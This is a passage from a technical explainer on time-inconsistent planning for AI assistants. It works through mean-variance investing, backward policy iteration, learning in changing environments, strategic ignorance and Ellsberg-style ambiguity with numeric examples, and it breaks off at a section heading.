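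0.1u + 0.05v + 0.05w − 0.01v² − 0.01w² − D²/8

At the maximum, a small change in any one stake leaves the score unchanged, which gives three conditions:

- For u, 0.1 − 0.1D = 0, so D = 1.
- For v, 0.05 − 0.02v − 0.025D = 0, so v = 1.25.
- For w, 0.05 − 0.02w + 0.025D = 0, so w = 3.75.

Putting v and w into D = 1 gives 0.4u − 0.25 = 1, so u = 3.125. The expected gain and the variance are both 0.5625, so the score is 0.28125. The agent stakes less after a gain and more after a loss because this narrows the gap between the two branches.

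**The naive re-planner** starts with the same plan and stakes 3.125. In the second period the gap no longer counts, so it stakes 2.5 after either result. Its expected gain is 0.3125 + 0.25 = 0.5625, the same as the precommitted plan's, but its variance is 0.04 × (3.125² + 2.5²) = 0.640625, so it scores 0.242.

| Plan | First stake | After a gain | After a loss | Expected gain | Variance | Score |
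|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 3.125 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.281 |
| Consistent | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Naive | 3.125 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5625 | 0.6406 | 0.242 |

The naive agent takes a large first risk because it expects to offset it later, and then doesn't. Over two periods, this lowers its score only a little. Over ten periods of the same investment, judged by the standard of the first date, the precommitted plan scores 4.16, the consistent plan 1.25 and the naive agent −10.7, far worse than never investing. The longer horizon strengthens the case for consistent planning over naive re-planning, but it also increases the loss from being unable to commit.

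### Finding the precommitted plan

The two-period precommitted plan had three unknown stakes. A 20-period plan with a separate stake for every possible history would have more than a million. Lesmana and Pun note that enumerating histories works for general criteria but soon becomes intractable, especially when chance is involved.

Li and Ng introduced a much better method for mean-variance problems, called embedding, in 2000, and Wang and Zhou adapted it to reinforcement learning in 2020. Bellman's recursion fails on the original score because the term ½(E[Z])² is a function of an expectation. If the agent already knew the expected gain m of the best plan, it could replace this term with its tangent line at m. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere else, so any policy that beat the best plan on the new criterion would also beat it on the old one. The best plan must therefore also be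 best on the new criterion, which is equivalent to minimizing the expected squared distance between the total gain Z and a target of 1 + m. This criterion contains no function of an expectation, so Bellman's recursion works.

In the investment example, the agent uses the recursion to set each period's stake at twice the remaining distance to the target, where 2 is the mean return divided by the mean squared return (0.1/0.05). On average this rule removes a fifth of the distance per period, so after two periods 64 per cent is left and the expected gain is 0.36 times the target. The target must also equal 1 plus the expected gain, so it is 1.5625 and the first stake is 3.125. After a gain of 0.9375 the distance is 0.625 and the stake is 1.25. After a loss of 0.3125 the distance is 1.875 and the stake is 3.75. These are the precommitted stakes, and the agent found them by searching only for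 the target.

Embedding is hard to extend to other criteria, such as those that depend on the current state. A more general approach treats the probability distribution of the state as the state, much as Carpentier and colleagues did for their stock manager. Bellman's recursion then applies again, but the agent has to plan over distributions rather than single levels of wealth. For mean-variance investment, however, the precommitted plan is easy to compute, so Lesmana and Pun's practical argument for a consistent plan doesn't apply to that problem, even though they test their own algorithm on it.

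### Backward policy iteration

Ordinary policy iteration starts with any policy, computes its values, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats. It works because the policy improvement theorem guarantees that each new policy is at least as good as the last in every state. In a time-inconsistent problem, both this guarantee and the principle of optimality fail.

The algorithm of Lesmana and Pun changes the order of the updates. It sweeps through the dates from last to first. At each date it does the following:

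1. It computes the corrected action values, assuming that later dates will follow the new policy that this sweep has just produced for them.
2. In each state, it switches to another action if that action has a strictly higher value than the old one.
3. Otherwise it keeps the old action, even if another is equally good.

It repeats the sweep until nothing changes.

Suppose the assistant with b = 0.5 starts with the precommitted plan for the tax job, "wait, act, act". The first sweep makes the same comparisons as backward induction, so it switches date 2 to waiting and then date 1 to acting. This gives the consistent plan, "act, wait, act", which a second sweep leaves unchanged.

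The algorithm lowered the plan's value at date 1 from −3 to −4, so it made the plan worse by the standard that the precommitted planner uses. The plan improved in a lexicographic order that starts from the last date. To compare two policies in this order, one finds the latest date at which their values differ. The new policy ranks higher if its values at that date are at least as high in every state and higher in at least one, whatever happens at earlier dates. Here the values at dates 1, 2 and 3 went from −3, −6, −10 to −4, −5, −10. The latest difference is at date 2, where the value rose from −6 to −5.

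Lesmana and Pun prove that every sweep which changes the policy moves it up in this order. The algorithm therefore never returns to a policy it has left, and with finitely many states and actions it must stop. When it stops, the agent at any date can't gain by changing its action at that date, so the result is a subgame perfect equilibrium. The proof limits the number of sweeps only to the number of possible policies.

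If the algorithm always picks the best action, it finds an equilibrium in one sweep and confirms it in the next, which amounts to running backward induction twice. The algorithm is more useful when there are too many actions to compare, for instance when the agent can stake any amount, because it can limit its search to actions within a fixed distance of the current one. If the values change continuously with the action and the range of actions is closed and bounded, this search still stops after finitely many steps in any given state, and with one more condition the whole sweep stops too. But it may stop at a local equilibrium, a policy that no small change at a single date improves, though a large one might.

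Hu and Zhou use a different method to turn a naive plan into a consistent one, for problems in which the agent only decides when to stop. Their agent first acts naively and observes what it does at every date. It then chooses its best action at each date, assuming it will later behave as it did before, observes the result, and repeats. The last date is right from the beginning, and each round gets at least one more date right, so with T periods the agent needs at most T − 1 rounds. In the tax job it needs one round. After seeing itself wait until date 3, it acts at date 1. Hu and Zhou propose measuring the severity of an agent's time inconsistency by the number of rounds it needs. For their gambler, this number rises the more she distorts probabilities.

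This method is slower because it updates the plan for each date using the previous round's plans for later dates, whereas backward policy iteration uses their updated plans.

### Ties and multiple equilibria

In a time-inconsistent problem, how the agent chooses between two equally good actions can matter a great deal when judged from an earlier date, whereas in an ordinary problem it doesn't matter. Suppose b is exactly 0.6 in the tax job. At date 2, acting weighs 6 and leaving 10 hours for date 3 also weighs 6. If the assistant would act at date 2, then waiting at date 1 weighs 3.6, less than the 4 for acting, so it waits. If it would wait at date 2, then waiting at date 1 weighs 6, so it acts at once. Both policies are equilibria, but the user spends 6 hours under the first and 4 under the second.

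An algorithm that broke ties at random could go back and forth between the two forever. Keeping the old action in a tie prevents this, but it also lets the starting policy decide the outcome. An assistant that starts with "wait, act, act" stays there, while one that starts with "wait, wait, act" ends at "act, wait, act". Lesmana and Pun acknowledge that the choice can affect how well the resulting policy performs. A designer could instead break ties in favour of the earlier date, which here means acting at date 2, or by some measure of the user's welfare. These two rules give different results in this example, since the first leaves the user two hours worse off.

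### Problems without a last date

An assistant that works for someone indefinitely has no final date, so it can't plan by working backwards from one. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, give a small example of what can go wrong. The agent incurs a penalty of 2 at every date the job is unfinished. It can also choose an effort level between 0 and 1, which is the probability of finishing the job at that date and adds a penalty of up to 4. A penalty one date ahead counts half as much as one now, and after that the weight falls by only about 1 or 2 per cent per date.

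If the agent expects to finish the job at the next date, waiting adds half of 6, or 3, while finishing now adds 4, so it waits. If it expects to wait forever, waiting now adds about 99, so it finishes now. Therefore, neither "always finish at once" nor "always wait" is an equilibrium. The agent is indifferent only if it expects to put in an effort of about 0.485 at every later date, and putting in the same effort today is then an equilibrium.

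If the agent can only choose between full effort and none, no rule that is the same at every date is an equilibrium unless the agent randomises. If the rule may depend on the date, finishing the job at every third date is an equilibrium. Leaving the job adds 3 when the next finishing date is one date away and 3.94 when it is two dates away, so the agent waits. On a finishing date, skipping would delay the job by three dates and add 4.89, so the agent finishes. But the first finishing date can be date 1, 2 or 3, so there are three equilibria, with costs of 6, 5 and 5.94 respectively, judged from date 1. Ending the problem at some distant last date doesn't reliably select one of them, because extending the problem by one date moves every finishing date by one.

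Cao and Wang report from earlier work by Bayraktar and colleagues that an equilibrium without randomisation may not exist, even with finitely many states. Both groups therefore let the policy assign probabilities to actions and add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads these probabilities. The bonus makes the probabilities change smoothly in cases where a tiny change in the values could otherwise make the agent switch actions. This smoothness allows a proof that an equilibrium exists. Cao and Wang then let the bonus shrink to zero and show that some sequence of these equilibria approaches an equilibrium of the original problem. Their proof covers problems with infinitely many states and unlimited rewards, provided that neither the rewards nor the typical movements between states grow too fast.

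Policy iteration can fail to find an equilibrium even when exactly one exists. The version that Cao and Wang study computes the best response to the current policy, evaluates the result and repeats. In the example of the unfinished job, with a small entropy bonus, there is only one equilibrium, but the algorithm ends up alternating between a policy that finishes the job with a probability above 0.999 and one that finishes it with a probability of about 0.01, because each is the best response to the other. Lesmana and Pun's algorithm avoids such a cycle by working backward in time, but it needs a last date to start from.

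If the agent discounts the future strongly enough, the cycle disappears. Cao and Wang prove that the error then shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. They also bound how much an agent could still gain by deviating at a single date. One part of the bound comes from the entropy bonus and shrinks with it. The other comes from stopping after finitely many steps, and additional steps reduce it more slowly when the bonus is smaller. If the bonus is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, so a designer has to balance the two errors.

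If the agent can act at every instant, the extended equations become a system of partial differential equations. *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time* (2016) derives this system and lists whether solutions exist and are unique as a hard open problem. *Me, myself and I* (2020) introduces a related system whose solvability is necessary and sufficient for that of the control problem, and also covers cases in which the past matters beyond its effect on the current state. These results characterise a consistent plan, but a designer still has to solve the equations to compute one.

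### From planning to learning

So far the agent has known the probabilities of the outcomes of its actions, but a learning agent has to estimate the action values from experience. In 2021, Lesmana and Pun derived two learning versions of their algorithm, one that stores values in tables and one that gradually adjusts a parameterised policy. Both keep the backward order of the updates. The proofs assume that the values are exact and that the algorithm sweeps through every state, and the learning versions don't meet either assumption.

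They tested the second version in two simulated markets, each with one risky asset and a riskless one paying 2 per cent a year. The investor rebalanced 100 times over one year and wanted a high mean and a low variance of final wealth. The risky asset gained an average of 20 per cent a year in one market and lost 20 per cent in the other, with a volatility of 30 per cent in both. Training lasted 5,000 rounds. After about 1,000 rounds, the average return and its standard deviation settled at 35 and 50 per cent in the rising market. In the falling market, where the investor profits by betting against the asset, they settled at 45 and 60 per cent. The stake in the last period reached the theoretical value after about 2,000 rounds.

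That value, like the stake of 2.5 in the two-period example, is the mean return in excess of interest divided by the product of the variance and the investor's aversion to variance. The paper's printed formula squares the numerator, which doesn't agree with its derivation. Without the square, the formula predicts average returns of about 32 and 47 per cent and standard deviations of 50 and 61 per cent, close to what the experiment found.

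The experiment shows that the method can reproduce a known answer under favourable conditions. Lesmana and Pun built the form of the solution into the program, so it only had to learn the mean and variance of one asset's return. They also started its value estimates near the true ones. They didn't compare the method with any other learning method.

Earlier learning programs also used time-inconsistent criteria, but it is unclear which kind of plan they learn. Some train several ordinary learners with different exponential discount factors and combine the results to imitate human impatience. According to Lesmana and Pun, nobody has established in what sense the resulting policy is optimal. Cao and Wang classify learning methods for such discounting as attempts to find precommitted plans. So a program won't necessarily produce a consistent plan just because it discounts as people do.

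Recent work has mostly supplied theory that was missing in 2021. Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, study policy iteration with an entropy bonus when the agent acts continuously up to a fixed end date. According to Cao and Wang's summary, the algorithm converges exponentially fast to the only equilibrium, so the cycling in their own example depends on the lack of an end date. Cao and Wang also bound how much the agent can still gain by deviating, and describe this bound as the first of its kind for a time-inconsistent problem. They demonstrate convergence on a six-state problem.

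These algorithms still assume a known model. For agents that have to learn in continuous time, *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) calls progress so far "very limited". Agents in this field usually explore with random policies, but these cause conceptual and technical problems when the goal is an equilibrium, so the paper develops a method with non-random policies. Researchers can now say under which conditions some of these algorithms will find a consistent plan, but they have demonstrated the algorithms only on problems far smaller than those an assistant would face in managing somebody's paperwork or savings.

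## How should the plan change as the agent learns about a changing environment?

An agent with a stable standard never regrets its policy when foreseen news arrives, as long as it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Suppose that, just before date 2, an assistant that counts every hour of its user's time equally still has the tax job to do. The job again takes 6 hours if done at date 2 and either 2 or 18 hours, with equal chance, if done at date 3. The assistant is about to read a report on whether the tax office will introduce the simpler form, and such reports are right 80 per cent of the time.

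Before reading the report, the assistant can plan what to do in each case. There is a 40 per cent chance that the report will be favourable and right, and a 10 per cent chance that it will be favourable and wrong. Waiting after a favourable report adds 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 18 = 2.6 hours to the expected total, while acting adds 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the assistant plans to wait. When a favourable report arrives, Bayes' rule divides these probabilities by 0.5, the chance of getting such a report. This doubles both figures, to 5.2 hours for waiting and 6 for acting, so waiting is still better. After an unfavourable report, waiting would add 14.8 hours on average, so the assistant acts, as planned.

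This is Bellman's principle of optimality applied to new information. The expected value of a policy is a sum with one term for each thing the agent might learn. Updating only rescales these terms, so the best response to each piece of information stays the same. The outcome may still be bad. If the favourable report was wrong, the user spends 18 hours, but waiting was the right choice given what the assistant knew.

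Agents built on language models may not update in this way. A Bayesian's forecast today equals the average of the forecasts it expects to make after the next observation. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence that the predictions language models make from the text they are given often violate such constraints. They propose a separate controller that keeps explicit probabilities about the task and treats the language model as one source of evidence. Without something like this controller, an agent might abandon a good plan even though its standard was stable and it had foreseen the news.

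### How much weight a new observation deserves

When an agent estimates a fixed quantity, each new observation should get less weight when it arrives than the one before it did. In *Time-inconsistent Markovian control problems under model uncertainty*, Bielecki, Chen and Cialenco give the new observation a weight of 1/(t+1) and the old estimate a weight of t/(t+1), so the estimate is a simple average. After a year of weekly observations, a new one gets a weight of less than 2 per cent.

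This rule does badly in a non-stationary environment, where the rules governing state changes or rewards drift or jump. Old observations describe a quantity that has since changed, and the longer the agent has been averaging, the more slowly its estimate adjusts.

Suppose instead that the quantity takes a random step every period, with variance q, and that each observation includes random noise with variance r. Let P be the variance of the agent's error just before an observation. The agent should then move its estimate a fraction K of the way to the observation, where K = P/(P + r). This method is the Kalman filter, and it gives exactly the same result as Bayes' rule if the steps and the noise are normally distributed.

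The observation reduces the variance of the error to Kr, and the next random step adds q. After a while these two effects balance, so that P = Kr + q. The definition of K also gives P = Kr/(1 − K). Setting the two equal gives

K²/(1 − K) = q/r

so the weight depends only on how large the drift is compared with the noise. If the ratio is 0.5, K is 0.5, and the last three observations make up 87.5 per cent of the estimate. If the ratio is 0.01, K is about 0.095, and it takes the last seven to make up half. Unlike 1/(t+1), this weight never falls to zero. The agent has to get the ratio roughly right, though, because too high a K makes it chase noise and too low a K makes it lag behind.

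### From a new estimate to a new stake

In the two-period investment, the consistent stake was the mean return divided by its variance, or 0.10/0.04 = 2.5. Suppose K is 0.2, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.05, and the asset returns −0.1. That is 0.2 below the estimate of 0.10, so the estimate falls by a fifth of that gap, to 0.06. With the variance unchanged, the stake falls to 0.06/0.04 = 1.5. The agent is still following the same policy, which is to divide its current estimate of the mean return by the variance.

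According to Lesmana and Pun, the standard procedure is to estimate the parameters and then substitute the estimates into the formula for the consistent policy. *Entropy Regularization as Robustness under Bayesian Drift Uncertainty* (2026) notes that expected returns are hard to estimate and that plugging in the estimates leads to unstable allocations. In the example, one bad period cut the stake by 40 per cent.

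The procedure also treats each estimate as final. The agent chose its first stake of 2.5 by assuming that the mean return would still be 0.10 in the second period, although it knew it would revise that estimate. An agent that plans for its own learning takes the revision into account. Suppose that in each period the return is equally likely to be 0.2 above or below the current estimate. After a first return of 0.3, the estimate rises to 0.14 and the second stake will be 3.5, with an expected gain of 0.49. After a first return of −0.1, the second stake will be 1.5, with an expected gain of 0.09.

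A good first result therefore also improves the prospects for the second period, which widens the gap between good and bad outcomes. With a first stake of u, the expected total is 0.3u + 0.49 after a good result and −0.1u + 0.09 after a bad one. This gap adds 0.04(u + 1)² to the variance. The part of the score that depends on u is 0.1u − 0.02(u + 1)², which is highest at u = 1.5. An agent that accounts for its future learning stakes 1.5 at the start and scores 0.17. An agent that treats its estimate as final stakes 2.5 and scores 0.15, although both make the same second stakes.

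Bielecki and colleagues plan for learning by making the current estimate part of the state, alongside wealth. The policy then gives the stake for each combination of the two, and working backwards accounts for future estimates as well as future gains. The state has two dimensions when only the mean is unknown. It has three when the variance is also unknown, which they say makes an ordinary grid of states extremely inefficient, so they fit a statistical model to simulated paths instead.

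Their agent also guards against the worst parameter values in a range that shrinks as data come in. They compared it with one that keeps the original range throughout. Each agent invested 100 over 52 weeks, on 2,000 simulated paths per setting. When only the mean was unknown, the two did about equally well, which isn't surprising because the standard error after 52 weeks is still 0.23 per cent, larger than the true mean of 0.19 per cent a week. When the variance was also unknown, the learning agent scored higher in all four settings, but by very different amounts. It scored 99.4 against 76.1 in one setting and 88.3 against 88.2 in another.

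The experiment shows that learning can help a consistent planner, but not how much anticipating that learning adds, because no agent in the comparison simply planned with its latest estimate. The experiment also kept the true parameters fixed. If they had drifted, the range would have kept shrinking around outdated values.

### Learning a consistent policy by trial and error

A learning agent can also adjust its policy directly, without first estimating the environment's parameters. Dai, Dong and Jia (2021), in *Learning Equilibrium Mean-Variance Strategy*, do this for an investor who doesn't know the market's parameters. To explore, the agent draws each stake at random from a normal distribution, and its criterion includes a bonus for randomness. The paper proves that, in the market model it uses for learning, the mean of this distribution equals the consistent stake of an investor who knows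 the parameters.

The amount of exploration is less satisfactory, because if volatility is constant, the consistent agent explores just as much on the last day as on the first. One would expect it to explore most at the start, when it has the longest time to use what it finds. Dai and colleagues explain this partly by the bonus, which is the same at every date, and partly by the game between the agent's current and future selves, which don't coordinate their exploration. A precommitted investor in a related model explores less over time. A designer can make the consistent agent do the same by shrinking the bonus over time, but then has to choose how fast to shrink it.

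In simulations, the learned strategy differed from the theoretical one by 0.5 to 1.6 per cent in single runs, and by 0.35 per cent when averaged over five runs. When the agent had only noisy observations of the market's state, the averaged error was 2.73 per cent. Each run used 50,000 simulated one-year paths. The expected return varied within each year, but the rule governing it stayed the same for the equivalent of 50,000 years, far longer than in any real market.

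*Exploratory Mean-Variance with Jumps* (2025) reports that a program that learns a consistent strategy made a profit in 13 of 14 tests on 24 years of market data. Profit is a weak test, however, because many strategies make money when prices rise, and the agent's aim was a good balance of mean and variance. Learning by trial and error also does not favour consistent plans in particular. In *Mean–Variance Portfolio Selection by Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Jia and Zhou (2025) learn the precommitted strategy in a similar way, also without estimating the market's coefficients.

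### Guarantees in environments that keep changing

Researchers in non-stationary reinforcement learning study how much reward an agent must lose while it adapts to changes in its environment. They usually measure this loss as dynamic regret. In each episode, or run through the task, the loss is the expected reward of the best policy for the environment at that time minus the expected reward of the agent's policy. Dynamic regret is the sum of these losses over all episodes.

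An agent can adapt by forgetting on a schedule. *Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity* (2026) divides the period into equal batches and restarts the learner at the start of each. Short batches waste time on relearning, while long ones leave the agent with outdated data. For a rough calculation, suppose learning a fixed environment for n episodes adds about √n in regret, and each sudden change spoils at most the rest of its batch. With N changes in T episodes and batches of length L, relearning contributes T/√L and the changes contribute up to NL. These are equal when L is (T/N) to the power 2/3. For 10,000 episodes and 10 changes, this gives batches of 100 episodes and a total regret of about 2,000.

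An agent that knew when the changes happened could restart exactly then. It would have about ten stretches of 1,000 episodes, each adding about 32 to its regret, for a total of about 320. In general, its regret grows as √(NT), which is slower growth with the number of episodes than under scheduled restarts. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) proves that no algorithm can guarantee a better rate when the environment changes abruptly. If changes keep coming at a constant rate, N grows in proportion to T and so does √(NT), so the average regret per episode doesn't shrink however long the agent learns.

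A schedule also requires the designer to know how much the environment will change. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures this by a variation budget, the total change in rewards and transition probabilities from episode to episode. An assistant's designer would rarely know this number in advance. Giving old data less weight, or using only recent data, raises the same problem, because someone has to choose how quickly to discount or drop the old data.

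MASTER, the best-known method presented as needing no such knowledge, now looks unreliable. Gerogiannis and colleagues found an error in its proof that they believe nobody can fix. They also calculate that, in their simplest experiments, MASTER's test for change could not trigger before about 10¹⁹ episodes. Their own method, DARLING, achieves the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors, but only if changes are far enough apart and random actions reach every state often enough.

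Transformers, the networks behind language models, can in principle carry out adaptation strategies of this kind. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a near-optimal bound on their dynamic regret. Its experiments compare a transformer with two algorithms and their variants, but only on linear bandits, where an agent chooses repeatedly and the expected reward of each choice is a linear function of known features.

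DARLING and MASTER address problems in which the agent adds up rewards by the same standard throughout. Dynamic regret compares the agent's rewards with those of the best policy for each episode. For an agent with b = 0.5, the best policy depends on the date from which it is judged, so it isn't obvious which policy to use for the comparison. A guarantee for consistent plans would need a different measure, such as the gain from deviating, which Cao and Wang bound.

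### When a consistent planner is better off not knowing

Free news can't harm an agent with a stable standard, because the agent could always ignore it. A consistent planner lacks this protection because it can't count on ignoring the news later. Suppose that in the three-date job with b = 0.5, the work at date 3 takes either 8 or 18 hours with equal chance, or 13 on average. Without news, the assistant acts at date 2, because the work would take 6 hours then and the expected 13 hours at date 3 count as only 6.5. It therefore waits at date 1, when the 6 hours of work at date 2 count as 3.

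Now suppose the assistant learns at date 2 whether the job would take 18 hours or 8 at date 3. Acting at date 2 weighs 6. If the job would take 18 hours, waiting weighs 9, so the assistant acts. If it would take 8, waiting weighs 4, so the assistant delays. Judged at date 1, these outcomes weigh 3 and 4, so the information raises the expected weight from 3 to 3.5 and the user's average time from 6 hours to 7. A precommitted planner would act at date 2 whatever it learned, because by the standard of date 1 both 8 and 18 hours at date 3 are worse than 6 at date 2.

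*Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) analyses a person who enjoys something that may harm her later and can find out for free how harmful it is. If she can't commit herself, she may stop learning before she knows the answer, because her later selves would act on what she learned. The paper shows that all her selves are better off when she stops early than if she learned everything.

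The three-date job works the same way if the assistant can look only at date 1. If it learned that the job would take 8 hours at date 3, it would have to choose between acting at once and waiting until date 3, each with a weight of 4. If it learned that the job would take 18 hours, it would act at date 2, with a weight of 3. Looking therefore gives an average weight of 3.5, compared with 3 for not looking, so the assistant chooses not to look.

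If the assistant can also look at date 2, it will, because by the standard of that date, looking reduces the expected weight from 6 to 5. It can then stay ignorant only by committing at date 1, for example by not signing up for the tax office's alerts. But an assistant that can commit could have fixed the date of the job instead.

A designer can often do better by filtering the news. Suppose the job would take 2 hours at date 3 with probability 0.1, 8 hours with probability 0.3 and 18 hours with probability 0.6. Without news, the assistant acts at date 2, which has a weight of 3 as judged at date 1. Telling the assistant at date 2 exactly how long the job would take raises the weight to 3.1, because the harm from waiting when the job would take 8 hours outweighs the benefit from waiting when it would take 2. Suppose instead that the assistant gets an alert only if the job would take less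 than 6 hours. It then waits after an alert and otherwise acts at date 2, which lowers the weight to 2.8.

New information can lower an agent's score even when the agent isn't impatient. In the investment example with learning, the agent that foresaw its revisions scored 0.17. If it couldn't see the first result before making the second stake, it would stake 2.1 and then 2, and score 0.205. Seeing the result leads it to stake most after a gain, which increases the spread that its earlier self wanted to limit. This may help explain why the learning agent studied by Bielecki and colleagues sometimes does better than one that knows the true parameters, an observation they leave for future work.

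The usual rule for deciding when an assistant should check for updates is to compare the value of the information with the resources needed to get it. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend this rule for agents that call on other tools and models. Drift is a reason to check more often. If the variance of the drift per period is 0.05 times the variance of the observation noise, the variance of the agent's error doubles after four periods without an observation. But for a consistent planner, the value of a check can be negative even when the check takes no resources, so the agent also has to predict what it would do with the answer.

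It would be risky to build an assistant that avoids information on these grounds, because the notice it leaves unread might contain something it hadn't foreseen, such as an earlier deadline. Ignorance can also make it easier to act on the bias. In an experiment reported in *Strategic Self-Ignorance*, 58 per cent of participants chose to ignore free information about the calories in a meal, and as a result those at risk ate significantly more. An assistant that learned from its user's habits when to read information might copy this behaviour. If the designer can store the standard of date 1 and have the assistant apply it later, the assistant can safely read everything.

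### Changes outside the agent's model

Bayes' rule can only shift probability between possibilities that the agent has considered. If the agent gives an event a probability of zero, no evidence will raise that probability. An assistant that had never considered that the tax office might want certified copies would keep its old model and explain the extra hours as bad luck.

An agent can detect that its model is wrong by monitoring its forecasting errors. If the model behind a Kalman filter is right, the errors average zero and one error doesn't help to predict the next. In the investment example, the chance of ten returns in a row falling below the estimate would then be about one in a thousand. Such a run would be good evidence of a change if the agent were tracking a single asset, but an agent that tracked a thousand quantities should expect about one by chance in any ten periods. A stricter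 test gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect real changes.

DARLING applies this idea to reinforcement learning. Every so often, the agent runs a probing episode in which it acts at random, and it uses the results only to test for change. It needs these episodes because a good learner rarely tries actions it believes are bad, so it would not notice if one of them had improved. For each combination of state, action and step, the agent records the rewards and the next states. It then uses a statistical test to check whether two averages, one before some point and one after it, fit the record much better than a single average does. If they do for any record, the agent discards what it has learned and starts again.

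In ten simulated environments, DARLING earned more reward than every method Gerogiannis and colleagues compared it with, but detecting changes may not have been the reason. In the hardest tests, the environment changed about every 76 episodes. For a problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, their formula makes about one episode in 2,600 a probing episode at the start, far too few to catch such frequent changes. They acknowledge that almost all their experiments violate the assumptions behind the guarantee.

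An assistant could not copy this method directly. It can't take random actions with somebody's savings, and a tax return is due only once a year, so there is no long record to test. But it can make harmless checks, such as downloading the current form and comparing it with last year's before it decides to wait. An alarm or a changed form shows that the old model is wrong but doesn't show what should replace it. When the model may be wrong, Papamarkou and colleagues recommend that the agent update cautiously, and that it hold back or refer the decision to a person if its confidence is fragile.

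## What if the agent cannot put a single probability on what it does not know?

An agent that updates by Bayes' rule needs a starting probability. In the tax example, the assistant gave the simpler form a chance of 50 per cent, but a real assistant might have no basis for that number. If it can say only that the chance is between 50 and 90 per cent, it faces ambiguity, which means it represents its uncertainty by a set of probabilities because it can't settle on one.

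The agent then needs a rule for choosing with a set of probabilities. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the best-known one, the maxmin rule, in 1989. The agent works out each option's expected value under every probability in the set, then picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. When new information arrives, the simplest way to update is prior by prior, which means applying Bayes' rule to each probability separately. The results form the agent's new set.

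Ambiguity does not always make a plan inconsistent. Suppose an assistant that counts every hour equally is about to read the report on the simpler form. Every policy that involves waiting does worst if the simpler form is as unlikely as the set allows, so the assistant uses 50 per cent both before and after it reads the report. It therefore makes the same plan as it would with a single probability, and keeps to that plan. A conflict can arise only if the worst case differs before and after the news.

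### An urn with an unknown mix

Daniel Ellsberg made a problem of the second kind famous in 1961, and later economists added a stage at which the bettor receives new information. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent's user wins €90. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or black, and the user wins €90 if the bet is right.

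A plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow. There are 60 of these balls whatever the mix, so the chance of winning is 2/3 and the plan is worth €60. A plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow. There may be no yellow balls, so this plan guarantees only a 1/3 chance of winning and is worth €30. Before the draw, the agent therefore plans to bet on black.

Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. If the urn contains no black balls, the ball must be red. If it contains 60 black balls, the chance of red is 30 out of 90. The chance of red is therefore at least 1/3, while the chance of black could be zero, so the agent prefers to bet on red.

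| Bet if the ball is not yellow | Guaranteed chance of winning, before the draw | Guaranteed chance of winning, after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 2/3 | 0 |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The agent's ranking changed even though it foresaw this news, isn't impatient and updated every probability correctly. It changed because the chances of winning on black and on yellow had offset each other, since an urn with few black balls has many yellow ones. Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, a high chance of yellow can no longer make up for a low chance of black, but the urns with few black balls are still in its set.

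An agent that can commit itself bets on black, and the plan is worth €60. A naive re-planner also intends to bet on black, but later switches to red. A consistent planner foresees the switch, so it values leaving the choice open at only €30. It would pay up to €30 to fix the bet on black in advance. It would pay the same to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow, because without that information it would keep its bet on black.

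Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, gives the agent a safe alternative at the start, which pays half the prize if the ball is red or black and the full prize if it is yellow. This alternative is worth at least €45. The consistent planner takes it because leaving the choice open is worth €30 to that planner. The naive re-planner turns it down because it expects €60 from leaving the choice open, and then makes the switch that leaves it with a guarantee of €30.

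These amounts are guarantees, not forecasts. If half of the 60 balls are yellow, the plan to bet on red also wins with a chance of 2/3, and the user loses only protection against a bad mix by switching. How much that protection matters depends on how badly the worst case would hurt the user.

A program could also toss a coin to choose between red and black. After "not yellow", this gives a 1/2 chance of winning whatever the mix, which would raise the value of the open choice to €45. But if the coin picks black, the agent will want to switch to red, because black guarantees only a chance of 0 while red guarantees 1/3. The coin therefore helps only if the agent can commit to the result.

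### Two principles in conflict

Now suppose a yellow ball wins nothing and the rest of the game stays the same. Before the draw, a plan to bet on black may have no chance of winning, since there may be no black balls, while a plan to bet on red has a chance of exactly 1/3. The agent plans to bet on red, and it still wants to after learning that the ball is not yellow.

Consequentialism is the principle that an agent should ignore branches that can no longer occur. A consequentialist agent that learns the ball isn't yellow must therefore ignore what yellow would have paid and make the same bet in both games. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to rank policies the same way before and after the news. An agent that satisfies both principles must then make the same plan in both games. The maxmin agent plans to bet on black when yellow wins and on red when it doesn't, so it violates at least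 one of the principles.

The conflict also arises under rules other than maxmin. Both plans give the same result if the ball is yellow, and under Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, a result that two options share should not affect the choice between them. Siniscalchi explains that dynamic consistency and Bayesian updating are closely tied to this principle. Aversion to ambiguity typically violates it, and so does distorting known probabilities, as the casino gambler does.

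Maximum likelihood updating doesn't remove the conflict either. Under this rule, the agent keeps only the probabilities that made the news most likely. After "not yellow", it would keep only the urn with no yellow balls, in which black has a chance of 2/3 and red 1/3. It would then stick to black in the game where yellow wins. In the game where yellow wins nothing, it would plan to bet on red but switch to black after the news. Hanany and Klibanoff point out in *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) that every updating rule in the earlier literature causes a reversal in at least one of the two games.

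### Planning around the reversal

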